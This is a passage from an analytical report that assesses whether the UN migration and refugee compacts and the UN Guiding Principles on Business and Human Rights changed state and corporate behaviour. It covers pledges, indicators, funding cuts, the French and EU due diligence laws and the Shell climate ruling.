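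Global Observatory's *Governing Migration beyond Washington* (2026) notes that Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic, Israel and others faced no significant consequences for staying out of the compact. The political risk therefore fell on the governments that endorsed it, while those that refused could gain votes at home. The compact was hard to accept for governments whose voters or coalition partners cared about its symbolism, although defenders of soft law expect non-binding texts to be easy to accept. As a result, the states that stayed in were disproportionately those where support carried little political risk.

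### Reports, pledges and the two forums

Reporting began quite well for a voluntary system. UNU-MERIT, a UN University institute in Maastricht, counted 86 states that filed national reviews in 2020 and 2021. Chetail counts 92 by the first forum, in May 2022, equivalent to about 60 percent of the states that had voted for the compact. Far fewer governments made specific promises. According to the IOM, the UN had received 158 pledges by the end of that forum, more than 100 of them from just 25 governments.

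Many of the reviews were thin. Colombia and Ivory Coast cited laws that give migrants access to services but left out practical barriers such as language. Canada and Gabon mentioned training programmes without describing the training. Western governments wrote mostly about data, smuggling, trafficking and legal routes for migrants, while Bhutan and Guatemala concentrated on their own citizens abroad. Chetail found that very few of the reviews included criticism from outside government. Farahat and Bast expect this when governments report on themselves.

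The 2022 forum weakened its Progress Declaration somewhat to adopt it by consensus. Colin Rajah, who coordinated a group of civil society organisations there, recounted that Algeria took an extreme position early in the drafting, which allowed the United States, Australia and some EU members to press for weaker language and still look reasonable. The drafters replaced "commitments" with "ambitions" in places, and the detention of children was among the most disputed subjects. Rajah was a disappointed advocate, but Chetail reaches a similar verdict and thinks the declaration may even be a step back from the compact. In return, Algeria and Chile, which had abstained in 2018, endorsed the compact at the forum.

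The second forum met in New York from 5 to 8 May 2026. Cities stood out there, partly because some had kept supporting the compact when their national governments had not. The Local Coalition for Migrants and Refugees' *IMRF Summary Report* (2026) counts 43 new pledges from 42 local and regional governments and their partners. São Paulo had kept up its commitment through Bolsonaro's presidency, and Chicago and New York City took part although the US government did not. Attending was harder than in 2022, however. The Local Coalition complains of short registration deadlines, smaller rooms and US travel restrictions, and city governments could attend only with their national government's approval or through a civil society group.

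In the 2026 Progress Declaration, states commit to respecting the human rights of all migrants, whatever their legal status, and to removing barriers that keep them from basic services. They promote a wider range of legal routes for migration and recommend giving legal status to irregular migrants "in line with national law". Norway's *IMRF*, a statement on behalf of eight European governments, welcomed the declaration's reminder that states must take back their own nationals, including those who do not return voluntarily. The Local Coalition judges the declaration less ambitious than its predecessor, and attributes this to a balance between governments that wanted more on rights and those that wanted more on sovereignty.

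The United States took no part in the forum, and on 11 May, three days after it closed, the State Department announced that it would not support the declaration. It accused the UN of trying to "facilitate replacement immigration in the United States and across the broader West" (Shakil and Psaledakis, 2026, *US rejects UN migration forum declaration, State Department says*). The UN's population office had used a similar phrase in a 2000 study, *Replacement Migration*, which calculated how many immigrants countries such as Japan and Italy would need to offset ageing and shrinking populations. According to the Global Observatory, most demographers read the study as a thought experiment, and the compact's negotiators started from a different premise. The US statement went further than the 2017 objection, which had been about sovereignty. *Reflections From the 2026 International Migration Review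 Forum (IMRF)* (2026), by the American migrant rights network NNIRR, quotes its declared aim: "not to 'manage' migration, but to foster remigration". Remigration is a term the European far right uses for sending immigrants, and sometimes their descendants, back.

On 20 May the General Assembly had to vote on the declaration, which it had not had to do for the previous one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*, a press release on that day's meetings, gives 147 votes in favour, 6 against and 23 abstentions, while the Swiss FDFA (2026), Switzerland's foreign ministry, records 32 abstentions, including its own. The United States, Israel, the Czech Republic, Poland, Italy and Slovakia voted against. Hungary, which had voted against the compact in 2018, did not. Italy's delegate, speaking for the four EU members that voted against, complained that the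 text blurred the difference between regular and irregular migration. Opposition had grown even though governments had weakened the declaration since 2022.

### Laws and programmes

A reporting government has an incentive to present what it was doing anyway as implementation of the compact. Checking whether the measure, or something close to it, existed before December 2018 helps identify such cases.

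| Measure | Link to the compact | What existed before |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait's ban on employers keeping domestic workers' identity papers | Kuwait reported it under Objective 4, on legal identity | The ban is in a law of 2015 |
| Argentina's community sponsorship of people fleeing war | Argentina reported it under Objective 5, on legal routes | Private sponsors had brought in Syrians since 2014 |
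| Germany's action plan on integration | Germany reported it under Objective 16, on inclusion | Germany had national integration plans from 2007 |
| Brazil's National Policy on Migration, Refuge and Statelessness | A Brazilian official presented it at the 2026 forum | A migration law of 2017 provided for such a policy |
| Chicago's pledge to "remain a Welcoming City" | The city pledged it for the 2026 forum | Chicago passed its Welcoming City ordinance in 2012 |
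| Albania's migration strategy for 2024–2030 | Albania told the 2026 forum that it matched all 23 objectives | Albania had a migration strategy for 2005–2010 and has been an EU candidate since 2014 |
| Portugal's national plan for implementing the compact (2019) | The plan is named after the compact | No such plan, but a fairly open immigration policy |

Kuwait's is the clearest case, because its law dates from 2015 and so cannot have implemented a compact that states adopted in 2018. Chetail adds that the Kuwaiti authorities enforce the law poorly. The other cases are less clear. The compact may have helped officials in Brazil or Germany defend a programme or get money for it, and a new strategy can differ from the old one in ways that matter to migrants, but each of these measures already had supporters who wanted it for other reasons.

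Portugal has the best claim to have been influenced by the compact. Its government adopted a national implementation plan in August 2019, which would not exist without the compact. It is harder to say whether Portugal's policies would have differed, because the government that wrote the plan already favoured immigration. Despite the plan, a new government in June 2024 abolished the procedure that let people who had arrived without the right visa apply for residence after finding work. Governments had praised national implementation plans at the 2022 forum but left them voluntary.

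The compact did create some institutions. The UN set up a network of its agencies to support the compact, with a trust fund for projects, and the cities' scheme has collected 181 pledges since 2022 from 125 local governments and their networks in 51 countries. The Local Coalition says, by its own count of its own scheme, that these pledges have mobilised more than $90 million, but 43 percent of the newest ones depend on less than $100,000 each. Nearly three quarters of those who pledged for the 2026 forum were new to the scheme, so it is reaching new cities, though they might have acted without it.

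Nobody set a baseline at the start, either. Governments did not ask for indicators to measure progress until 2022, according to the UN Secretary-General's report *Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration* (2024). Without early indicators, researchers cannot easily make even the crude comparison with the day of signing that Downs and colleagues suggested. Comparing members with the states that refused to join is no better, because those states include some of the governments most determined to reduce immigration.

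Deaths in transit are a poor measure of the compact's effect. Secretary-General António Guterres told the 2026 forum that governments had opened more legal routes and improved search and rescue (UN Geneva, 2026). His report for the same meeting put the number of people who had died or disappeared over two years at more than 15,000 (UN Geneva, 2026). The Global Observatory, citing the IOM's count, gives nearly 8,000 for 2025 and more than 82,000 since 2014, an average of slightly under 7,000 a year. Recent years have been worse than that average, but this is not evidence that the compact failed. The number depends on wars, border enforcement and smugglers' routes, and nobody knows what it would have been without the compact. It also depends on how many deaths officials record. Better migration data is the compact's first objective, so progress on it could raise the recorded toll.

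### The fear of a compact that binds through the courts

Governments that stayed out often argued that the compact would become binding over time. Austria's leaders warned in 2018 that it might grow into customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them and accept them as law. They also feared that it might create a right to migrate. These fears had some basis, because judges do use soft law to interpret binding rules. In early 2019 the European Commission's legal service argued in an internal opinion that the compact could have legal effects for EU members through the EU's development policy. Hungary's government publicised the opinion as proof that it had been right to reject the compact.

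Governments that supported the compact shared some of this worry and put their reading of it on record. Bulgaria declared in 2022 that it considered neither the compact nor the outcomes of its reviews binding. In May 2026 Norway, speaking for eight governments, welcomed that the Progress Declaration does not "seek to interpret existing international law", a point aimed at judges' use of such texts. Lithuania (2026), which abstained, called the compact "political and aspirational" and said that it changes no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. Such statements make it harder for a court to treat the compact as customary law, because a rule becomes customary law only if states accept it as law.

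No court is known to have decided a case because of the compact. A judge, or an Advocate General advising the EU's Court of Justice, may mention it, but the mention has influenced the case only if the outcome would otherwise have been different. Chetail argues at length that the compact has legal effects, so he would have had good reason to cite a ruling that turned on it. His main judicial authority is instead a 1955 opinion on General Assembly resolutions by Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge of the International Court of Justice. Lauterpacht thought that a state may disregard an Assembly recommendation but must consider it in good faith and explain itself if it does. Eight years is a short time for custom to form, so the governments that refused the compact may yet be proved right about its legal risk, but that risk has not so far materialised for any government that accepted it.

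Chetail and the governments that refused the compact agree that a text without obligations can shape the law, but disagree about whether it should. He argues that migration is so divisive that the only alternative to a soft-law text was no text at all. In his view, the compact gave states a shared list of problems and commitments, and a government that departs from its promises now has to give reasons. He acknowledges that the implementation record is disappointing. He objects to governments that treat the compact as an "à la carte" menu, and fears that it could become a "smokescreen" for violations of migrants' rights.

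The claim about giving reasons has some support. As the Global Observatory points out, the US administration could have stayed away in May 2026 without comment, but it explained its absence publicly. But it had rejected the compact from the start, so it owed nobody an explanation, and the Global Observatory suspects that the rejection was popular with the administration's voters. Few of the governments that signed have explained their failures. They have mostly left the awkward objectives out of their reports.

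Chetail's other argument for compliance is weaker. He quotes the legal scholar Dinah Shelton, who found compliance with non-binding norms "extremely good" and thought a binding text would probably not have improved it. Downs and colleagues would ask how much those norms required. The compact's demanding parts mostly restate treaty duties, and its new parts let governments choose their own actions.

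Chetail is more convincing when he argues that soft law can help migrants only alongside binding law. The UN has had a treaty on the rights of migrant workers since 1990, but the compact's drafters mentioned it only once, in a footnote, and didn't urge states to ratify it. When Chetail wrote, 58 states had ratified the treaty, none of them Western. He suspects that Western governments found the compact a useful way to avoid binding commitments on labour migration.

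## The Global Compact on Refugees

The 1951 Refugee Convention forbids governments to return refugees to danger, but it has no rule on who should pay for looking after them. Neighbouring countries bear most of the cost, and many are poor. At the end of 2024, low-income countries had 0.6 percent of the world's wealth but hosted 19 percent of its refugees, according to the *Global Compact on Refugees Indicator Report* (2025) from UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency. The Global Compact on Refugees aims to share the burden more evenly without a new treaty.

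The General Assembly affirmed the compact on 17 December 2018, two days before it endorsed the migration compact. The refugee compact is "not legally binding" and operates through voluntary contributions (paragraph 4, ReliefWeb copy). It has four objectives: to ease pressure on host countries, to make refugees more self-reliant, to open more routes to third countries, and to support conditions in countries of origin that allow refugees to return in safety and dignity.

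Governments had agreed on these objectives before the compact existed. They appear in the Comprehensive Refugee Response Framework, which governments attached to a declaration in September 2016 (UNHCR, *New York Declaration for Refugees and Migrants*). The framework then became one of the compact's four parts (IISD, *UNGA Votes to Adopt Global Compact on Refugees*, 2018). A reform that fits the compact's objectives may therefore owe more to the 2016 framework, or to whatever led governments to agree on it, than to the compact.

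### Pledges, forums and indicators

Unlike the migration compact's forum, the Global Refugee Forum exists to collect specific pledges. UNHCR and Switzerland host it every four years. It met in 2019 and 2023 and will next meet in 2027. Governments, companies, charities, cities, universities and refugee groups pledge money, resettlement places, legal changes or services. Each pledge goes into a public database, and the pledger later reports on its progress. Officials meet halfway between forums to review progress, most recently in December 2025.

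UNHCR also tries to pair pledges, a process it calls matching. For example, a host government might promise to admit refugees to state schools, and a donor might promise to pay for the extra teachers. In principle this gives each side a reason to keep its word, because the donor can stop paying if the reform stalls and the host can halt the reform if the money doesn't arrive. Since 2023 there have also been joint pledges, in which many organisations commit to the same aim. There are now 47, with more than 1,300 partners.

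UNHCR and governments agreed in 2019 on indicators to measure progress, and revised them in 2022. The 16 indicators, four for each objective, include the amount of aid for refugees and their hosts, the share of refugees legally allowed to work, and the number resettled in other countries. UNHCR publishes the results every two years.

This is much more than the migration compact has, but it lacks a proper baseline from before 2018. The aid figures begin in 2020 because donors did not agree until 2022 on how to label refugee projects in their reports to the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps aid statistics. The comparable figures on the right to work begin in 2022.

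More data on refugees is one of the compact's clearer effects. The OECD began tracking refugee aid to supply the compact's indicators. Nine countries, including Uganda, Thailand and Morocco, have included refugees or other displaced people in a national census for the first time, and over 100 of the pledges made under the compact concern such statistics.

### What became of the pledges

By November 2025 the database held 3,440 pledges, half of them from 2023. According to UNHCR's *Pledge Stocktaking Report* (2025), 20 percent of all pledges were fulfilled, 43 percent were in progress and 3 percent were at the planning stage. Pledgers had filed no update on the remaining 34 percent. They reported 93 percent of the pledges from the first forum, in 2019, as fulfilled or in progress, compared with 42 percent of those from 2023.

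These figures come from the pledgers, who have an interest in reporting progress and little reason to report failure, so the unreported third probably includes many abandoned pledges. A company that stops reporting to the UN Global Compact for business loses its membership, whereas a pledger that doesn't report stays in the refugee database.

The count also gives every pledge the same weight. Papua New Guinea naturalised more than 3,000 refugees from West Papua, permanently ending their refugee status. Law firms and legal charities gave over 390,000 hours of free legal help, almost 50 percent more than they had pledged. Downs and colleagues would argue that a pledge exceeded by that much was probably not very demanding. The database doesn't record what pledgers had planned to do anyway, so it can show compliance but not effectiveness.

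The financial pledges are somewhat easier to judge. At least 41 governments and other donors have paid out at least $2.6 billion on pledges made since the start of the 2023 forum. That is about a tenth of the aid that UNHCR's estimates imply for refugees in poorer countries in 2024 and 2025. Some of the money would presumably have gone to refugees even without the forum.

Matching has worked less well. UNHCR counts nine matches that helped countries improve their asylum systems, such as Denmark with Kenya and Canada with Mexico. But many of the host countries' promises to change policy lack detailed costing and a lasting donor, and UNHCR concludes that goodwill has led to little financial or material support.

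### One pledge, from Geneva to a shop in Ethiopia

Ethiopia, which hosts one of the world's ten largest refugee populations, pledged at the 2023 forum to give refugees a larger part in the economy, strengthen their social protection and include them in national statistics. Its 2019 Refugee Proclamation already gave refugees a right to work, but that right was hard to use without detailed rules and identity papers.

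The government, UNHCR and the World Bank surveyed refugees' livelihoods in 2022 and 2023. UNHCR says the results informed a directive the government issued in 2024, which implemented the right to work for recognised refugees and asylum-seekers. Refugees also began to receive digital identity cards, which a separate 2023 law had created.

One of these refugees, 31-year-old Yasin Mohamed, grew up in the Kebribeyah camp after his family fled Somalia in 1991. Without a card, he could not register a business, open a bank account or get an electricity connection. He received his card in October 2024 and opened a small shop in the family compound with 20,000 birr (about $140) from his father. He later expanded it with a loan of 100,000 birr from Inkomoko, an organisation that supports refugee businesses.

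The chain from promise to shop is unusually complete, but it began before the pledge. Ethiopia had promised work permits for refugees at a summit in New York in 2016. Its parliament passed the refugee law in January 2019, a month after the General Assembly affirmed the compact and eleven months before the first forum, so officials must have been drafting it before either event. The 2023 pledge more plausibly contributed to the directive, since it gave the government an audience and helped bring in donors such as Germany, which matched one of Ethiopia's pledges with money for jobs. Even so, having passed the law, the government would have needed such rules at some point.

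UNHCR chose Yasin's case to illustrate success, and one shop doesn't show how many other refugees have managed the same. Refugees who arrive later may find it harder to do so. In October 2026 the High Commissioner, Barham Salih, told UNHCR's executive committee that registration in Ethiopia had stopped for tens of thousands of people, according to Ammon News' *UN refugee agency's funding shortfall is impacting refugees worldwide, chief says* (2026). Without registration, people are unlikely to get the card that the rest depends on.

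### Aid, resettlement and the right to work

One indicator from each objective gives a fair idea of the record, though none of the changes is easy to attribute to the compact.

| Objective | Indicator | Earlier figure | Later figure | What else affected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease pressure on host countries | Aid for refugee situations in low- and middle-income countries | $14.1 billion (2020) | $14.4 billion (2023) | Donors spent far more on refugees at home after Russia invaded Ukraine |
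| Make refugees more self-reliant | Refugees with full access to work in law | 56 percent (2022) | 62 percent (mid-2025) | More refugees live in rich countries, where the law is often more favourable |
| Open routes to third countries | Refugees resettled through UNHCR | 116,528 (2024) | Under 25,000 (January to August 2025) | The United States and the EU cut their places |
| Support safe return | Refugees who went home | 1.6 million (2024) | Almost 2 million (first half of 2025) | Conditions in host countries got worse |

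Aid for refugees in poorer countries grew by 2.2 percent between 2020 and 2023, after inflation, while aid of all kinds grew by 19.5 percent. Roughly half of that overall growth was money that donors spent on refugees inside their own borders, which the OECD's rules count as aid for the first twelve months. By 2023 this domestic spending came to $33.3 billion, more than twice the $14.4 billion that reached refugee situations in poorer countries. The number of donors rose from 45 to 53, but the United States gave 32 percent of the total over the four years, and the 50 smallest donors together gave less than 3 percent. The compact was meant to spread the burden, but much of the funding still depended on one government. Using OECD projections, UNHCR expected aid to refugee situations in poorer countries to fall to about $13.1 billion in 2024 and to between $10.9 billion and $11.9 billion in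 2025.

Refugees' right to work improved more in law than in practice. UNHCR puts the share of refugees with unrestricted access to formal jobs at 47 percent, with no real change between 2023 and mid-2025. Refugees still lose jobs because of expensive permits, late identity documents and employers who don't recognise their qualifications. The share with a legal right to move freely, without which a right to work is of little use, fell from 72 to 67 percent between 2022 and 2024. UNHCR's own staff and experts make these assessments. The best outside check is an earlier study of 51 countries by the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington. It found that in 2022 at least 55 percent of refugees lived where governments significantly restricted their right to work in practice, which is broadly consistent with UNHCR's 47 percent.

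Refugee resettlement peaked under the compact in 2024, when it reached its highest level since 2016, but this only returned it to about its pre-compact level, and it then collapsed. Admissions by other routes, such as family reunification and work or study visas, held up better. Rich countries and Brazil issued 285,000 of these permits to people from the main refugee nationalities in 2023, compared with 257,000 in 2017, before the compact.

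Returns are a poor measure of success, because they also rise when refugees have nowhere else to go. More than 870,000 Afghans went back in the first half of 2025, many under pressure or through deportation. Many Sudanese returned because life in the host countries had deteriorated, even though Sudan was no safer. Aid for returnees grew by 6 percent between 2020 and 2023, while their number more than quadrupled.

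Wealthier countries hosted 27 percent of refugees in 2024, up from 14 percent in 2016. Such a shift was a goal of the compact, but the main cause was the war in Ukraine. UNHCR finds a slight improvement in burden-sharing even excluding Ukrainian refugees.

### The World Bank's money

The reforms that UNHCR cites most often were made in poor host countries, many of which were also receiving World Bank money. In 2017, a year before the compact, the Bank opened a special fund, now called the Window for Host Communities and Refugees, within its arm that lends to poor countries. According to the Bank, a country must host at least 25,000 refugees, or refugees equal to 0.1 percent of its population, and have both an adequate framework for protecting them and a plan with concrete steps for long-term solutions. The Bank judges whether the protection is adequate in consultation with UNHCR (World Bank,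 *10 things to know about the window for host communities and refugees*, 2022).

UNHCR and the World Bank estimate that meeting refugees' basic needs would cost $6 billion a year instead of $22 billion if refugees worked at the same rate as citizens. Most of the saving would go to donors, though, while the host government would have to find places in its schools and clinics and fears that the donors will then leave. Promises alone cannot solve this problem, so the window gives grants and cheap loans to the host government itself. It committed almost $5.5 billion to 21 countries over its first three cycles and has another $2.4 billion for the current one. In the countries drawing on it by 2023, it provided 44 percent of development spending on refugee situations in 2022 and 2023.

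Dempster and Ginn (2026), in *The World Bank's Window for Host Communities and Refugees*, credit this money with supporting new refugee laws in Ethiopia, Chad and Kenya, and with bringing more refugees into national schools, health care and social protection. They examined 100 projects and, according to the Center for Global Development, which published the study, held 33 interviews. Although they are independent of the Bank and UNHCR, many of the people they consulted worked for one or the other, or for the governments that got the money. Saying that the money supported a law is also a weaker claim than saying that it caused the law.

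UNHCR lists ten places that made significant progress on laws or policies for refugees' work and social protection: Cameroon, Chile, Ethiopia, Guatemala, Kenya, Mauritania, Norway, Scotland, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Five of them (Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Mauritania and Zambia) are among the window's 21 countries. As a rough comparison, about 24 percent of the window's countries made the list, against about 3 percent of all others. This gap is consistent with the money having worked, but selection could explain much of it. A government enters the window only if it hosts many refugees and has a plan for them, and such a government is more likely than most to pass refugee laws anyway.

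Dempster and Ginn also found the incentive flawed, because the most restrictive countries have received the most money per refugee and more welcoming ones have received less. Countries must pass a protection test to qualify, and Bangladesh and Pakistan both passed despite long-standing complaints about their treatment of refugees. After that, a country's allocation depends only loosely on what it does. The study recommends linking some allocations to policies and some payments to results. It also faults the Bank for having too few staff and too little incentive to press governments on sensitive subjects.

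It is hard to find much in these reforms that only the compact can explain. The window, the 2016 framework and the work on Ethiopia's law all came before it. The largest apparently new commitment at the first forum, in 2019, was the Bank's $2.2 billion, reported in Devex's *World Bank pledges $2.2B for refugees and host communities*. This was the window's allocation for its next regular cycle, which the Bank would almost certainly have provided without a forum.

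Kenya is a better case for the compact. Its refugee law dates from 2021, two years after the first forum, and the government has since adopted a plan to turn the Dadaab and Kakuma camps into municipalities. Both the compact and the Bank's money could have contributed, and their effects can't be distinguished by timing. The compact may also have made the Bank's conditions easier to accept, since a government could present them to its own public as its own pledge. In Mauritania, where the Bank provided $20 million, the health ministry took over the clinics in the refugee camp, and the average cost of a consultation fell from $47 to $9. The transfer counts as progress under the compact, but a pledge without that money probably would not have achieved it.

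### Cuts and the charge of regression

Funding cuts made the promises harder to keep in 2025. UNHCR's available funds fell from $5.2 billion in 2024 to $3.9 billion, and it cut its workforce by a third, according to Xinhua's *Severe funding cuts could leave nearly 8.3 mln without vital assistance* (2026). In September 2026 the agency estimated that 8.3 million displaced people could lose vital help. By 12 October it had received $3 billion of the $8.5 billion it needed for the year. It expected about $2.68 billion for 2027, although a donor conference in December might raise that figure.

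Resettlement places fell even more steeply. ICVA's *Global Refugee Forum Progress Review 2025* (2025), a joint statement by non-governmental organisations, reports a drop of 84 percent in one year, to 31,000 places. The United States, historically the largest resettlement country, cut its ceiling by 94 percent, and the EU cut its pledges by 75 percent. About 2.5 million refugees need resettlement in 2026.

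The organisations told the December 2025 review that they saw a "stark regression" from the ambition states had once shared. Their main example was Kenya, where a funding gap of more than $20 million had pushed water supplies below emergency standards, and over 800 refugees working as teachers, health staff and protection monitors had lost their posts. Kenya's new refugee law remained in force throughout. The organisations also blamed anti-refugee rhetoric and restrictive asylum policies, which money alone would not fix.

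UNHCR accepts most of these facts but not the conclusion. In UNHCR's *Outcomes of the Global Refugee Forum Progress Review 2025* (2025), Salih calls the compact "the principal vehicle for protection, solutions, cooperation, and accountability". He argues that pledging matters more when money is short, because it helps some partners step in where others have pulled out. The meeting produced about 30 new pledges, worth $1.37 billion. Syria made its first pledge, to help refugees return voluntarily and safely, and Germany matched it. The total is close to what UNHCR had lost in a single year, but the pledges may cover several years and much of the money may go to other organisations.

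UNHCR's argument has some support. Nineteen countries still offer resettlement, and several host governments have continued to move refugees into national schools and health systems. But the agency has not shown that this help would have gone elsewhere without the compact. UNHCR's *Oral update on the Global Refugee Forum Progress Review* (2026), delivered to its member governments in March, describes progress as "uneven and increasingly fragile" but still calls the compact a central framework. Participants in the review asked for clearer scopes, timelines and resources for pledges, and a simpler way of matching them.

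The retreat on resettlement fits the view of Downs and colleagues better than the norms theory. Governments kept their promises while doing so was easy or popular, and nobody could penalise the US government when it changed its mind. Reforms in host countries have lasted longer so far, perhaps because repealing a law takes more effort than lowering a quota, and perhaps because the World Bank is still providing funding.

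UNHCR also judges its own programme. It co-hosts the forum, writes the progress reports and supplies many of the assessments behind them, and it depends on funding from the governments whose pledges it records. It has reported the bad news on funding and resettlement. But its summary of the December 2025 meeting says that 20 percent of pledges were fulfilled and 45 percent were in progress, and omits the third with no update. Farahat and Bast would want an independent assessor for such a review, and the compact has none.

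The cuts are now also affecting measurement. UNHCR's 2025 report omits one of the 16 indicators, on returnees' identity documents, because the funding shortfall affected the surveys that supply its data. UNHCR's budget for 2027, the year of the next forum, has 8,540 posts, down from 16,126 in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UNHCR to face major budget, staff cuts* (2026).

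## The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights

Unlike the migration and refugee compacts, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights have no signatories and collect no pledges. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 governments, endorsed them in 2011, and they address every company, whether or not it has agreed to them. Researchers therefore cannot compare signatories with other companies, and their record consists mostly of influence. France, Germany and the EU turned the principles' central demand into law, though the EU has since cut its law back. A Dutch court also used the principles to interpret a company's duty of care.

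### Human rights due diligence

The three parts of the 31 principles cover the duty of states to protect people from abuse by companies, the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, and victims' access to a remedy. The duty of states was already in treaty law, but the responsibility of companies is soft law. Under Principle 15, which Shift's *Pillar 2* reproduces, companies should have a public commitment to human rights, a process of "human rights due diligence" and a way to remedy harm that they cause or contribute to.

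In human rights due diligence, a company looks for risks to other people, whereas due diligence in business usually means the checks a buyer makes to protect itself before taking over a company. In the process set out in GlobalNAPs' *Guiding Principle 17*, a company assesses the harm it does or might do, acts on what it finds, tracks whether its response works and tells the public. The process covers the company's own operations and any harm linked to its products through suppliers and other partners.

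A chocolate maker following the principles, for example, would trace its cocoa and learn that children harvest some of it. If its own low prices contribute to this, it should raise them and help remedy the harm. If it is connected to the harm only through a supplier, it should use its bargaining power to press that supplier to stop using child labor. A year later it would check whether fewer children were working and publish the result. It may deal with the most severe harms first, but the principles do not specify how much remaining harm is acceptable.

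### What made the text usable by lawmakers

In 2003, before work on the Guiding Principles began, a group of UN human rights experts approved draft norms that would have placed duties directly on companies. Business groups and many governments objected, and the governments on the UN's human rights commission declined to adopt the draft. In 2005 Kofi Annan assigned the subject to John Ruggie, who had designed the UN Global Compact for business.

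Ruggie spent six years on research and consultation. He circulated a draft in November 2010, invited public comment and revised the text (Backer, 2024). The Council endorsed the principles unanimously, according to the International Bar Association's *Business and Human Rights Guidance for Bar Associations* (2014). Lawmakers could therefore cite the principles as a consensus that included their own government and the main business groups.

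The Guiding Principles are more precise about procedure than the principles of the UN Global Compact, which ask companies to "promote" responsibility. A court can check whether a company has mapped its risks, and whether the map omits a factory, much more easily than it can check whether the company has promoted responsibility.

Other bodies then repeated the wording. The OECD added human rights due diligence to its guidelines for multinational companies in 2011 and later set it out in six steps. The International Labour Organization also included it in its declaration on multinationals. Governments that follow the OECD guidelines must run offices that hear complaints against companies, and due diligence has become a major subject of those complaints (TeachBHR's *Human Rights Due Diligence*). The Human Rights Council set up an expert working group and a yearly forum to spread the principles.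 Large companies had been hearing about the same procedure from these bodies for years before national parliaments became interested.

### The French and German laws

The first bills for France's duty of vigilance law date from November 2013, a few months after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers who sewed for Western brands. Campaign groups, unions and members of parliament pushed for four years before the National Assembly adopted the law in February 2017 (*The French Law on Duty of Care* (2018)). The memorandum attached to the 2015 bill presented it as a response to the international consensus in the Guiding Principles and the OECD guidelines, according to *The Yves Rocher Judgment* (Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen). The principles gave the law its procedure and legitimacy but did not make it inevitable, since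 the reason to act came from the disaster and the campaign.

France's duty of vigilance law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. Each must publish and carry out a yearly "vigilance plan" to identify and prevent serious harm to human rights, health and safety, and the environment. Courts can order a company to improve its plan, and people harmed by a breach can sue for damages (Gerner-Beuerle, Gomtsian and Schuster, 2026, *ESG Ratings and the French Duty of Vigilance Law*). Parliament also voted for fines, but the Constitutional Council struck them down. The duty covers only suppliers with an established relationship to the company, whereas the Guiding Principles cover the whole supply chain and companies of every size.

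Enforcement has been slow. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues count 13 lawsuits by June 2026, four of them seeking compensation. In the first substantive ruling, in December 2023, a Paris court found that the postal group La Poste had mapped its risks too vaguely, and an appeal court agreed in June 2025. A court first awarded damages in March 2026, against the cosmetics company Yves Rocher. Its Turkish subsidiary had dismissed 132 workers in 2018, many of them active in a drive to form a union. The parent's vigilance plans covered risks from suppliers and subcontractors but left out its own subsidiaries.

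Yves Rocher argued that local managers had carried out the dismissals and that a better plan might at most have improved the odds of preventing them. The court held that the company had enough information to foresee the danger, including a 2012 audit. But it excluded 72 of the 81 former employees who sued, because they had already accepted a settlement. Six of the other nine received €8,000 each, and the union received €40,000. The total of about €88,000 is a minor expense for a multinational, so the ruling matters mainly as a precedent for larger claims.

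Germany tried voluntary due diligence first. Its 2016 action plan on the Guiding Principles said that the government would consider a law unless at least half of companies with more than 500 employees were carrying out due diligence by 2020. A government survey found that only 13 to 17 percent met the standard. Parliament passed the supply chain act in 2021. It took effect in 2023 for companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, and a year later for those with at least 1,000. A federal agency can inspect companies, fine them and bar them from public contracts, but the act gives victims no new right to damages.

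The German test is this case's clearest measure of what the principles achieved without legal force. Five years after the principles were endorsed, the government gave large companies an explicit warning and four more years to comply, but most still fell short. In September 2025 the German cabinet nevertheless approved a bill that would weaken the country's supply chain act by ending companies' duty to report and limiting fines to serious breaches.

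### The EU directive and its reduction

The EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024. A directive sets goals that member states' laws must meet, so this one would have brought the procedure into the national law of all 27 countries. On 26 February 2025, before the directive applied to any company, the European Commission proposed to scale it back as part of a package to simplify rules and make European business more competitive. A first measure delayed the start by a year. The final text entered into force on 18 March 2026 (Exten-Wright, 2026, *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*). To Vima's *EU officially changes sustainability reporting and due diligence rules* gives the new thresholds and dates.

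| | Directive as adopted in 2024 | Directive as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | More than 1,000 | More than 5,000 |
| Worldwide turnover | More than €450 million | More than €1.5 billion |
| National laws due | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 to July 2029 | July 2029 |
| Damages for victims | A common EU rule | Left to national law |
| Maximum fine | At least 5 percent of turnover | 3 percent of turnover |
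| Climate transition plan | Required | Dropped |

The original directive would have applied from 2027 to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and later to smaller ones. The amended directive covers only the first group and starts two years later. Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Omnibus I* describes the change as a structural shift in who is regulated, as well as a delay.

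The core procedure and the French law both survived. In the Yves Rocher case, the Paris court also relied on the directive to decide which rights a vigilance plan must cover, although the directive did not yet apply in France and the EU was scaling it back. Yves Rocher had objected to its use for those reasons. Bright and colleagues report that the court treated the directive as evidence of a European consensus that due diligence should be mandatory.

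### Milieudefensie v Shell

Litigants have also used the Guiding Principles in court without a statute that incorporates them. Dutch law holds everyone to an unwritten standard of care towards others, and judges decide what it requires in each case. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, and other groups argued that Shell was breaching that standard by doing too little about climate change. They asked the judges to interpret the standard using human rights law and soft law, including the Guiding Principles.

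The Hague District Court (2021), in *The verdict*, ordered Shell to cut the group's net carbon emissions by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030. The judges called the UN Guiding Principles "an authoritative and internationally endorsed 'soft law' instrument", as Verfassungsblog (2021) quotes them. Shell said on its website that the principles informed its human rights policy, but the court held that Shell's endorsement was irrelevant because the principles express what society expects of every company. The judges also used the principles, which cover harm linked to a company's products, to help extend Shell's responsibility to its customers' emissions, though they required Shell only to make its best efforts to reduce those.

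It is hard to say how much the principles mattered to the result. They were one of 14 factors the court weighed, alongside climate science and the rights to life and private life. A judge who already thought Shell owed a duty of care could have issued a similar order without them, though probably with a weaker basis for including customers' emissions.

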